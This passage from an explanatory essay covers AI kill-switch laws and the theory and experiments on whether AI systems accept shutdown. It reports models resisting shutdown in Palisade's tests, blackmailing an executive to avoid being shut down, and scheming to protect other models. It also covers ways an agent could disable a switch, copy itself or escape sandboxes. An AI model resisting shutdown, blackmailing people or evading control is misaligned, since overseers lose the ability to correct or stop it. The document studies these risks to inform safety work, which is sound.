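Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He argued that rules for only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. Two years later, on 18 September 2026, he ordered a panel of experts to draft an AI safety guide and told it to consider a kill switch. The Indian Express quotes him blaming the federal government's "abject failure" to oversee AI. His order does not yet require companies to do anything.

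The most detailed federal proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026. It would require a company to be able to stop its model from running, cut off users and shut the model down. The initial definitions cover AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing, and companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them, so a laboratory with a very powerful model and no sales would be exempt unless officials changed the definitions. Roll Call (2026) reports that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covers.

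The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Covered incidents include a model sabotaging an order to shut it down, hiding its actions from monitoring or pursuing a goal nobody intended, as well as unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. Some of these could happen well before a catastrophe, so the Secretary might not have to wait for one. The company could appeal within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. It would also have to keep the model's weights, which investigators would need and somebody could use to restart the model.

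The definition excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a structured test, but the break-in happened outside it, on another company's machines. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the exemption applied, and the government's could argue that it ended when the agents got out, a dispute that would be hard to settle well in an emergency.

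A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. The fine would ruin a company with the minimum revenue of $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day. For a company with revenue of $50 billion a year, it would be about 15 per cent of daily revenue, and some managers might think it worth paying for a week's lead over a competitor. The government could also ask a court to intervene.

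In August, Lieu said Congress had to pass the bill that year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). Hall found it still in committee in mid-September, and it will lapse if it hasn't become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* (McEachran, 2026) describes two more bills from that September. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have a federal agency write standards for controlling agents. Tom Kean Jr, a Republican congressman, introduced the other, an AI Emergency Button Act.

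*You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reports that the British government has refused calls for a kill switch. The quotation in the headline ends with "created in the US". This is a fair point, because a British order might not stop a model running in Virginia. But a government could still want the power to stop systems running in Britain.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires makers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or in running essential services, to design them so that a person can oversee them. That person must be able to bring the system to a halt in a safe state, using a "stop" button or something similar, and must be aware of the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. In July 2026 the EU postponed these duties until December 2027 at the earliest. A separate part of the Act covers general-purpose models,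 such as those behind chatbots. It lets the European Commission ask a company to withdraw a model from the European market, and fine the company if it refuses.

| Measure | What it strengthens | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Reach, for copies the developer controls; use, through conditions written in advance; warning, through reports of incidents | Copies outside the developer's control; non-interference |
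| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | Use, through government orders; reach, for the company's own copies; warning, a little, through reports within 15 days | Downloaded and foreign copies; whether the model would accept shutdown |
| Newsom's order (in force) | Nothing yet | All four until the panel's advice leads to action |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 (postponed) | Warning and use, for the people overseeing one high-risk system | Copies used elsewhere; systems outside the high-risk list; non-interference |

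The American bill makes interference a reason to order a shutdown, which is useful if the interference fails. None of these measures would make a capable system's interference less likely to succeed.

### Attack, misuse and disruption

Anyone who gains control of a switch that can stop a widely used AI system can use it as a weapon. A hostile government could use it to disrupt hospitals and banks, or to disable AI systems that were defending against a cyberattack. Requiring several people to approve a shutdown would help prevent this, but it would also make the switch harder to use in an emergency.

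The trade-off is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose three officials each hold a key. Each official has a 90 per cent chance of being available and willing to act in an emergency, and an attacker has a 1 per cent chance of obtaining any given key in a given year. If these chances are independent, the results are as follows.

| Keys needed | Chance that the switch works in an emergency | Chance that an attacker can use it in a year |
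|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 99.9% | About 3% |
| Any two of three | 97.2% | About 0.03% |
| All three | 72.9% | 0.0001% |

Requiring two keys removes most of the danger from theft and makes the switch only slightly less reliable. In practice, the keyholders' chances of being compromised are not independent, since one bribe or one persuasive AI system might win over two officials in the same office. The keyholders should therefore work in different places and answer to different bosses.

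Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, described to Hall a stricter version of the licensed chip that would stop unless the authorities sent it a message every minute. People would have to act to keep the AI running, which helps if they are slow or undecided. But an attacker who blocked the messages could stop everything at once. And if a program sent the messages, as one surely would, somebody would again have to decide to stop that program.

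The rightful owner of a switch can misuse it too. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that after the Fable 5 order, some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to build its own AI. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on future models, but the department kept the right to reimpose them. If other countries respond by building models that Washington can't turn off, its use of the switch will have made later models harder to stop.

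Anthropic does not object to governments having this power. It argued that they should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law, but complained that the letter it received did not explain the security concern in any detail. The AI Kill Switch Act would at least require a report to Congress and allow an appeal in court. These safeguards might make officials more reluctant to misuse the power and companies more willing to accept it.

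The hardest objection to switching a system off is the harm to people who depend on it, because that harm grows with the system's success. The American bill tells officials to consider milder steps first, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities or moving essential services to an earlier version. These steps would work well against a fault that the earlier version doesn't share. But slowing down a system that was spreading or planning an attack might only give it more time.

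Regular practice could make a shutdown less disruptive. Netflix wrote a program called Chaos Monkey that turns off its own servers at random during working hours, so that engineers have to build a service that survives the loss. A regulator could ask hospitals, banks and power companies to do without their AI systems for a day each year. They would find out what no longer worked, and their staff would get some practice at doing the work themselves.

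## Why a machine might interfere with being switched off

People may notice a danger in time, decide to stop the machine, and find that it has already disabled the switch. The premise of non-interference is that this won't happen, and for most machines it is plainly true. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives the example of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. MuZero has no information about the people who could turn it off, and no move on a chessboard would stop them, so whether it shuts down depends only on what they want. An agent that can send messages, run code and copy files to other servers might be able to stop them. If it can, whether it shuts down also depends on its aims.

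Words such as "want" and "know" are shorthand here. For Thornley's purposes, an agent wants something if it acts as though it does, as MuZero acts as though it wants to checkmate its opponent. This definition doesn't require settling whether machines have minds.

### The robot that fetches coffee

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that some means are useful for almost any final goal. Money is such a means for people, since it helps both a woman who wants to sail round the world and a man who wants to open a school. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that continuing to operate is one for a machine. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) summarises his point that even a robot that is indifferent to its own survival has to survive if it can't finish its job otherwise. Nick Bostrom stated the general thesis in 2012, for a wide range of goals and situations.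 It has exceptions, such as a machine whose only goal is to be off.

Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee. The robot can predict that it won't deliver the coffee if a person switches it off on the way, so disabling the switch, if it can, makes delivery more likely. Russell turned this into a small decision problem during an online argument around 2019, recorded in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. The robot's only reward comes from fetching the coffee, a person has some chance of switching it off, and the robot has a button that disables the person. The best plan for getting the coffee includes pressing that button, however small the chance of being switched off.

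Suppose delivering the coffee is worth 1, nothing else is worth anything, and the person has a 2 per cent chance of switching the robot off. The robot can expect 0.98 if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it disables them, so it disables them. But if there is a 5 per cent chance that somebody else would respond by stopping the robot before it delivers the coffee, disabling the person is worth only 0.95, and the robot leaves them alone. The robot interferes only when doing so removes more risk to the delivery than it adds.

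The argument therefore depends on the robot having a goal that shutdown would frustrate, enough foresight to see this, and a way to interfere that would help that goal more than hurt it. The robot doesn't have to fear death or dislike people. The argument also depends on the robot caring about nothing that would count against interfering, and much of the dispute is about whether real machines would be like that.

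### Whether the drive has to be built in

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, has often said that machines will have no instinct for self-preservation unless people build one in. The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks stories of rebellious machines project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. Russell quotes both and replies that it makes no difference whether anybody builds in the instinct, because self-preservation will appear as a subgoal of whatever goal they do build in. He is right about this narrow point, because the arithmetic of the coffee robot doesn't involve an instinct.

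LeCun had better objections. He pointed out in the debate that once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no further reason to protect itself, and people can turn it off. This is true of any task with a clear end. But the task of keeping an office supplied with coffee never ends, and companies want agents that can work on long projects without supervision.

LeCun also thought that nobody clever enough to build a superintelligent machine would be stupid enough to give it an open-ended goal without safeguards. Cars without brakes would kill people, he said, but manufacturers include brakes. In the coffee example, he thought a penalty of 10 for harming a person would be enough to make the robot leave people alone. Russell answered that companies leave out important things all the time. LeCun had cited Facebook's decision to stop selecting posts to get as many clicks as possible as evidence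 that people can correct a bad objective, but Russell thought the case showed that a company had given a very powerful system the wrong objective.

Both readings fit the facts. Facebook could correct its mistake because the program that chose the posts couldn't stop the company's engineers from changing it. The case is good evidence that people make such mistakes and can fix them in machines that don't interfere, but it can't show what would happen with a machine that could interfere.

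The neuroscientist Tony Zador, who had written an article with LeCun, objected that killing people is rarely a good plan for a robot that isn't all-powerful, because people would retaliate. Retaliation is the 5 per cent risk in the example above, and it is a good reason to expect weak machines to leave the switch alone. It is a weaker reason when a machine could interfere quietly, for instance by copying itself to another server. Zador added that an all-powerful robot could put a force field around its off switch instead of killing anyone. Russell replied that this was one of the things he was trying to prevent.

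As a last resort, LeCun proposed building a second machine only to neutralise the first. He expected the second machine to win every time if both had similar computing power, reasoning that specialised machines beat general ones. He also suggested that AI systems could set the goals of other AI systems. Fellow AI researcher Yoshua Bengio warned that such automatic judges tend to be biased, and that a system trained hard to satisfy a fixed judge can end up doing something narrow and useless.

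Bengio suspected that the two sides differed partly about how much risk to accept. He thought LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of getting the goals right, and that Russell would not be. If getting them wrong would kill all eight billion people, the remaining 0.1 per cent chance amounts to eight million expected deaths. But Bengio gave 99.9 per cent only as an illustration, and nobody in the debate had a way to estimate the real figure. *Review of debate on instrumental convergence between LeCun* later doubted that the debate had changed many minds.

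### The off-switch game

Russell's remedy is to stop giving machines fixed goals. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who include Russell, study this idea with a simple game between a person and a robot. The robot aims to do what is best for the person but isn't sure what that is. It can take the action it is considering at once, without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait, leaving the person free to switch it off.

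Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 0.7 chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 0.3 chance of doing 20 worth of harm. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits, and the person always knows whether the action is good, she allows it if it is good and stops it if it is bad. Waiting is then worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, so the robot does best by leaving its switch alone.

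If the person never makes mistakes, waiting for her decision is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out well or badly, because the robot learns something about the action from her decision. A switch that only lightning could trip would not help in this way, since lightning is as likely to interrupt a good action as a bad one.

Now suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability e. She allows a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so waiting is worth

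0.7 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 20 × e = 7 − 13e.

This is more than 1, the value of acting at once, as long as e is below 6/13, or about 0.46. So the robot would defer even to someone who was barely more accurate than a coin toss. If it were more confident that the action is good, it would defer only to someone who makes far fewer errors.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a faultless person | Error rate above which the robot does better to act |
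|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

A robot that is confident its action is good expects to lose by waiting for a person's decision, mainly because she may wrongly forbid the action. If the robot is 99 per cent confident and the person errs 10 per cent of the time, it expects to lose 0.99 from good actions she stops and only 0.02 from bad actions she allows.

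Sometimes the robot would be right to bypass the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone, and think the car shouldn't give the child a way to turn it off. But the calculation uses the robot's own confidence, which may be mistaken. A machine that is 99.9 per cent sure a disastrous plan is good has the same reason to ignore a sensible operator as the car has to ignore the toddler.

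People usually make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. To allow for this, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set the probability that the person permits an action worth U at

1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)),

where a larger β means a more error-prone person. If β is 5, she wrongly stops an action worth 10 about 12 per cent of the time, but allows one worth −20 less than 2 per cent of the time. The robot with 70 per cent confidence still does much better by waiting, which is worth about 6.1 against 1 for acting. The robot with 99 per cent confidence does better by acting, which is worth 9.7 against about 8.7. It would bypass a person who catches 98 per cent of the harmful actions.

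Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible about what people want, because it then couldn't tell which action is worth proposing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that uncertainty beyond what the evidence justifies makes the robot less valuable, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. So a company that made its product more deferential this way would also make it less useful.

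Their model also lets the robot learn what the person wants only by seeing whether she presses the switch. They note that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, consult those sources, and then decide for itself. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) analyses a later version of the game and supports the basic lesson that, if the human makes mistakes, a robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain what the human wants, though uncertainty alone may not be enough.

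### Hearing an order and doubting it

The robot in the game can ignore the person even if she isn't foolish. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adapts an example of Russell's in which Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely, so booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If Rob asks and Alice's answer is perfectly reliable, there is a 90 per cent chance that she says yes, and the booking is then worth 45 on average, so asking is worth 40.5.

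Asking therefore adds only 0.5. If her answer is misleading more than about 1.2 per cent of the time, Rob does better by booking without asking. The line could be so bad that a "no" sounds like a "yes". Alice could also be lying, or deceiving herself about what she likes. A designer could make Rob assume that people never mislead anyone, but an assistant with that belief would be bad at many jobs that involve people.

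One argument for deference is that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off on average. Neth points out that when Rob defers to Alice, Rob also gives up the option of ignoring her answer. If Alice's answer is misleading 2 per cent of the time, Rob loses nothing by listening to her, but will book the hotel whatever she says.

The claim that information is always worth having assumes that the machine maximises expected value and is certain it will update its beliefs correctly. A machine that gave extra weight to the worst outcome might avoid some information, because evidence can be misleading. In many large problems, no computer can update exactly because the calculation is too large, and a machine that knows it might update wrongly can have a reason to refuse even free information.

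None of this proves that machines will often refuse to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already allowed for human error, and Neth's 1.2 per cent comes from the same kind of arithmetic as the table above. His stronger point is that the machine's starting beliefs about human preferences and people's reliability may be as hard to specify as the preferences themselves. The game was attractive because the machine would ask about those preferences, so nobody would need to write them down correctly, but whether it asks depends on its starting beliefs. He also thinks that one failure could be enough if the machine's action were irreversible.

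A machine can have a reason to avoid being switched off even when the person never makes a mistake. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025) let each player know things the other doesn't, and found that the best strategy sometimes has the AI avoid shutdown. Suppose a kitchen robot can see that a cloud is steam, but its owner thinks it is smoke. She would be rational to switch the robot off, but it would serve her better by finishing dinner. Garber and colleagues also found that allowing limited communication between the human and the AI can even make the AI defer less.

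### Theorems about shutdown

Elliott Thornley studies shutdown without assuming that the agent has any particular goal. In his simplest setting, the agent can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to cause them to press it, and its choice affects only the chance that someone presses it. He proves that the agent will try to prevent people from pressing the button if it prefers the outcome where the button stays unpressed, and will try to cause them to press it if it prefers the outcome where they do.

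Suppose an agent assigns a value of 10 to carrying on and 4 to shutting down. If it leaves its off button alone, there is a 50 per cent chance that people will press it, so the agent's expected value is 7. If interfering cuts that chance to 10 per cent, the expected value rises to 9.4, so the agent interferes.

The proof rests on six assumptions about the agent:

- Its preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is on offer.
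- If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- It prefers a better chance of whatever it prefers.
- It doesn't mind exchanging chances of one outcome for chances of another that it likes equally well.
- It thinks at least one step ahead.
- It doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what follows.

Most of these assumptions are hard to avoid if the machine is to be useful. For example, an agent that didn't think one step ahead could hardly run an errand. The last assumption is the most natural one to try to make false, because people could try to train machines to dislike tampering.

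The theorem also would not apply to an agent that is indifferent to whether anyone presses the button, but Thornley's second theorem shows why such indifference is difficult to achieve. Suppose an agent discovers between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long one, and prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long run. If the agent can rank the two runs in every pair as better, worse or equal, and does so consistently, it can rank them as equal in at most six pairs. For example, if three facts in a short run are exactly as good as two in a long one, they must be worse than three in a long one. So in at least 30 of the 36 pairs, the agent has some preference about how long it runs.

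Tampering with the button usually takes time and computing power, but an agent may do it anyway. Thornley's third theorem concerns agents that will sometimes give up a little now for more later, as nearly every useful agent must. He shows that such an agent will in some cases accept a loss now to influence the button later, and that more patient agents will accept bigger losses.

Thornley starts from an agent's preferences and works out what it will do. In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar asked which preferences training is likely to produce. Thorstad (2026) describes and criticises their result in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. A reward function assigns a score to every situation an agent might be in. Training can check those scores only in the situations that come up, so many different reward functions fit the training equally well. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent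 is equally likely to learn any of them.

The agent then meets a new situation, in which it can either shut down for good or move to other states that it can keep returning to. If shutting down is the best choice under some reward function, swapping the score for being shut down with the score for one of those other states produces a new function that fits the training just as well. But if the agent cares enough about the future, shutting down is no longer the best choice under the new function. With nine such states, each reward function that favours shutdown has nine counterparts that don't, so shutting down is the best choice under at most about one function in ten.

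### What the theorems leave out

The philosopher David Thorstad doesn't dispute the mathematics. He argues that the theorems don't establish the conclusion people draw from them, that machines would resist a request to stop when carrying on would lead to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. He thinks that conclusion requires assuming a good deal more about the machine.

The coffee robot's only goal is to fetch coffee. Thorstad points out that a real agent may have many goals, possibly including respect for what people want. Staying on would help such an agent fetch the coffee but might harm its goals as a whole. A catastrophe would also ruin most goals that depend on people. For example, an agent told to increase a company's sales would have no customers left.

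Another philosopher, J. Dmitri Gallow, tested instrumental convergence in his 2025 paper *Instrumental Divergence* by imagining an agent with randomly chosen desires. He found that such an agent would tend to favour choices that leave less to chance and keep more options open, but he thought this only weakly supported predictions of catastrophe.

A request to stop can change what an agent prefers. Thorstad's dog wants to eat something disgusting that he has found on a walk, but when his owner objects, his preference changes and he drops it. Thornley's theorem is about an agent choosing what to do with its shutdown button, and Thorstad adds an earlier step in which a person may ask the agent to shut down. The agent may take this request as evidence that carrying on is more dangerous than it had thought. If it also respects people, it will care whether it has disobeyed a request, whereas Thornley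 assumes it cares only about what happens afterwards.

How much a request to stop matters depends on how much harm the robot thinks its action could do. Suppose a robot is 99 per cent sure its action is worth 10, and a person who errs 10 per cent of the time tells it to stop. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the action is harmful rises from 1 per cent to about 8 per cent. If the harm would be 20, acting still has an expected value of about 7.5, so the robot carries on. If the harm would be 500, the expected value falls from 4.9 before the request to about −32 after it, so the robot stops. This supports Thorstad, because a robot that cared about people would take a warning most seriously when the possible harm was catastrophic.

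Thorstad's third objection is to the assumption that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training. Somebody who has learned not to steal will walk away from an unattended albino snake, even if they have never seen one. Under Krakovna and Kramar's assumption, an agent trained not to steal ordinary snakes would be as likely to take the albino as to leave it. Today's models instead learn general ideas such as theft and apply them fairly reliably to new cases. This is a strong objection to the one-in-ten calculation, but it leaves open whether a model has learned the right general idea about shutdown, since unusual emergencies may be rare in its training.

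Russell had already answered an argument similar to Thorstad's. The roboticist Rodney Brooks said that no program could be clever enough to subvert human society without understanding the problems it was causing people. Russell replied that the machine might fully understand those problems and still give them no weight, because its goals didn't include avoiding them. In the example with the robot, a machine with such goals would count the harm of 500 as zero. The request to stop would give it more information about what people wanted but wouldn't change what it did, except perhaps by alerting it that somebody was about to switch it off.

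Thornley doubts that training a machine to dislike tampering would give much assurance, because engineers can't yet explain or predict much of what their systems do and because "tampering" is a complicated idea. It would have to cover cutting a cable, flattering the operator and making a copy on another server. Thorstad answers that a machine, like his dog, can sometimes disobey without being a danger to people. He says the training is needed only if the machine is already disposed to cause a catastrophe and to ignore emphatic warnings about it.

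The disagreement is about how likely training is to produce a capable machine that cares too little about people to listen to them. Thorstad is right that the theorems can't settle this. They show what follows if a machine has certain preferences, and evidence about which preferences real machines have must come from elsewhere. But the off switch is supposed to keep people safe even from badly misaligned machines. Someone who expects the machine to leave the switch alone out of respect for people can no longer claim this, because they are relying on the machine to behave well.

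Neth notes that nothing in the design of today's language models obviously corresponds to a rule for maximising expected value. A model answering a question about pasta may have no plan that shutdown would interrupt. The theorems fit better as systems come to act like planners with stable goals, which developers are trying to build when they make agents for long tasks.

### Machines designed to accept shutdown

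A corrigible machine lets the people responsible for it correct it, change it or shut it down. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues listed four requirements for such a machine. It should tolerate or help its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off, and should not deceive or manipulate them. It should tend to repair safety measures that break, and it should preserve the programmers' control as it develops, for example if it builds other machines.

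One early idea was to adjust the machine's score so that it always expects to do equally well whether or not somebody presses the button. The machine then gains nothing by preventing a shutdown or by keeping the button working. If the button's cable lay across the shortest route to the coffee, an indifferent robot might cut it to save a few seconds. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that the best Soares's group could achieve was a robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

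Thornley has since worked on agents that are neutral about how long they run. The fact-finding agent would still prefer five facts to four when the runs are the same length, but would have no preference between a short run and a long one. His second theorem assumes that an agent can rank every pair of outcomes, so it doesn't apply to such an agent. Thornley and colleagues trained simple agents this way in small grid worlds, where an agent moves from square to square collecting coins and can step on a button to postpone its shutdown. They rewarded the agents for collecting coins efficiently and for choosing at random between short and long runs. According to Thorstad, the agents learned to do both almost perfectly.

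Thorstad thinks neutrality makes an agent give up too much. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short run, or ten if it postpones its shutdown. An ordinary agent always postpones and collects ten, while a neutral agent postpones half the time and averages 5.5. The gap would widen if the long run offered a hundred coins. He compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that he will be richer if he doesn't pay his taxes, whether or not he goes to jail. That person mistakenly treats the jail sentence as fixed, when paying would help to prevent it.

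This drawback matters for a machine that has to look after itself, such as a Mars rover, which shouldn't be neutral about driving off a cliff. It matters less in a data centre, where the design is meant to let people decide how long an agent runs, and they can run it for longer if they want more coins.

*What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, an online essay, describes a subtler problem with an agent that is neutral about shutdown but prefers good jobs to dull ones. The agent could get people to press the shutdown button on days when it has a dull job, and stop them from pressing it on days when it has a good one. If it balanced the two, it would spend more of its time on good jobs without changing the total chance of shutdown, but people would no longer decide when to press the button.

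Thornley replies in the comments that a further rule should prevent this: an agent should never choose an option that does worse than another for every possible time of shutdown. Suppose the effort of blocking the button lowers the agent's score by 1. If the agent leaves the button alone, it gets 1 from a short run and 3 from a long one. If it blocks the button, it gets 0 or 2. Blocking is worse in both cases, so the agent should leave the button alone, even though blocking makes the long run more likely. The rule works only if resisting shutdown always lowers the agent's score for a run of a given length. It would not obviously exclude an action that was worth taking anyway and happened to make the agent harder to stop, such as copying itself to a faster server.

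A stranger proposal is to make shutdown the machine's main goal. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer's paper for the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, develops this idea, which other researchers had also explored. A machine of ordinary ability can't reach its off switch, so it helps people instead. If it becomes dangerously capable, it uses its new abilities to turn itself off. Conitzer compares this to a safety valve that opens when the pressure gets too high.

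To arrange this, Conitzer puts the machine inside two nested sandboxes, with the off switch between them. The inner sandbox is deliberately weak, so that any ability that would worry people is enough to escape it. The outer one is as strong as the developers can make it. For example, the developers could set up a public web page that opens the inner sandbox when anyone visits it. A machine that gained unrestricted access to the internet, or learned to manipulate a person into visiting the page, could then switch itself off within moments and would have no reason to do anything else first.

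Conitzer lists many ways for this to go wrong. The machine might blow up the world to make sure it is off, or build other machines to check that it stays off. It might delay its shutdown to prepare for it in ways people might not like. The developers might also overlook a dangerous ability that doesn't open the inner sandbox. The plan also depends on giving the machine the goal the developers intend, which is the problem they were trying to avoid. Being off may be easier to specify than everything people care about, but today's training methods can't guarantee that a machine will have even that goal.

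The developers may be a weak point. If a machine shut itself down, they would learn that it was more capable than they had thought, and they would also lose a product. Conitzer worries that they would strengthen the inner sandbox and turn the machine back on, repeating this after each shutdown until the machine could do dangerous things in the world but could not reach its switch.

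## Experiments on whether AI models accept shutdown

Researchers can test whether today's models interfere with shutdown by telling a model that it is about to be shut down and recording what it does. The best-known test comes from Palisade Research, which also ran the self-replication study of May 2026. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues published the test in 2025 and revised it in 2026. They asked thirteen leading models to solve a list of maths problems, and a model had to run a command to get each new problem. Partway through, the model saw a notice that running the command again would shut it down.

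Thorstad explains that a model counted as resisting if it went on to answer later problems, which it could do only by preventing the shutdown. Failed attempts did not count. The three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

In those runs, the shutdown would have kept the models from finishing a task. When the researchers added a line to the user's message telling the models to allow the shutdown, o3 resisted in 2 per cent of runs and GPT-5 in none, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72 per cent. Telling Grok 4 to allow the shutdown even if it interrupted the task only lowered the rate to 67 per cent. The rate fell to 2 per cent when the instruction gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction". Even at that rate, if a company tried to stop 30,000 agents, about 600 would resist.

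A developer would probably put such a rule in the system prompt, the hidden instructions that take priority over anything the user types. Schlatter and colleagues found that models obeyed the rule less often when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal analysis, points out that even a firm instruction is only one more consideration for the model to weigh.

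### Clearer instructions

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) work on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies why models behave as they do. In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, they suspected that the models were confused about what people wanted. They built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran each version 1,000 times. Their standard was stricter than Palisade's. The model passed only if it asked for the next problem straight away, which triggered the shutdown. It failed if it looked around first, even if it then complied.

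| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| To complete the problems | 7% |
| That a shutdown notice might come, and that it must comply | 84% |
| That complying came before everything else, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model would replace it after it was wiped | 100% |
| To shut down only after handing in its answers | 100% |

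OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs of each of the last three versions. A perfect score over 1,000 runs doesn't prove that a model never resists, but a model that resisted more than about 0.3 per cent of the time would be unlikely to achieve one.

Gemini sometimes failed while trying to obey. It stopped responding because it treated that as the way to shut down, so the researchers' clearer instruction included a direction to keep asking for problems. In other runs it seemed to treat the notice as a puzzle. In 89 per cent of the runs where Gemini was warned and still failed, its written reasoning raised the possibility that the notice was part of the challenge. One of the researchers compared this to an escape room, where a player who hears that taking the key will end the game early may assume the announcement is a trick.

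Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that this test gives little evidence about whether models value their own survival. They see the results as a warning about accidents, in which an agent does harm because nobody told it clearly what took priority. They don't claim that their wording would work elsewhere, and Palisade's own clarified instructions worked less well. They also didn't test Grok 4, the model that resisted most, so confusion may or may not explain its resistance.

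### The blackmail experiment

In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave a model control of a fictional company's email. The model could learn from the messages that an executive planned to shut it down at five o'clock that afternoon, and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

Lynch and colleagues tested sixteen models from several companies. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often misunderstood the story. In an adapted version, o3 blackmailed him in 9 per cent of runs and o4-mini in 1 per cent. But o3 was among the three models that resisted shutdown most in Palisade's test, so the two experiments evidently don't measure the same trait.

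The researchers stressed that the scenario was contrived. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) notes that they had deliberately removed less harmful options and had not seen such behaviour in real use. An inbox containing a threat, a secret and a deadline also resembles the start of a thriller, and a model that has learned from many stories might simply continue the plot. But Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55 per cent of runs where it wrote that the situation was real, compared with 6.5 per cent where it wrote that it was in a test. The artificial setting may therefore have lowered the rate of blackmail, although the model's statements are uncertain evidence of what it believed about the situation.

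The forum post *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction* raises the possibility that unclear instructions could explain the blackmail too. They can't be the whole explanation, because models told not to do such things still resorted to blackmail, though less often. But the experiment doesn't show that the models had a general wish to survive. A reader of Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post quoted a version of the experiment in which the model had no assigned goal and its replacement would have the same priorities. Most models still blackmailed the executive, but they gave different reasons. Some reasoned that they had been good for the company, so shutting them down must be bad for it. Others didn't believe that the replacement would have the same priorities, and some wrote that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic suspected a mixture of causes.

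### Finishing the task or staying on

A model that resists shutdown may be trying to finish its task or to keep running for its own sake. These explanations predict different behaviour in some situations.

| Situation | If the model only wants to finish | If it wants to keep running | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| The order comes after the task is done | It accepts | It resists | Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini accepted every time |
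| The shutdown is permanent | It may resist more, since it can't resume the task later | It resists more | Resistance rose in Palisade's test; the DeepMind team saw none under a clear order |
| A successor will do the same work | It accepts | It resists | Most models in the blackmail experiment still resisted |

The first result is the clearest, and it suggests that the models resisted shutdown to finish their task. Palisade's researchers agree. They titled their revised paper *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*, and they say they never claimed that the models had a drive to survive. The third result does suggest such a drive, but less clearly, because a model that didn't trust its successor might have resisted for the sake of the work.

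In another Google DeepMind study, described in Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), self-preserving sabotage dropped to almost nothing when the researchers removed language stressing the goal's importance from the prompts. They added that businesses almost never use such language in their own prompts.

Models that aim only to finish their tasks could still be dangerous, as Russell's example of the coffee robot illustrates. A commenter on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post made this objection, arguing that a model could work out in each conversation that it should avoid shutdown, without any lasting wish to survive. The commenter expected such reasoning to grow stronger as developers train models on longer tasks, and thought nobody could list every harmful shortcut in a prompt.

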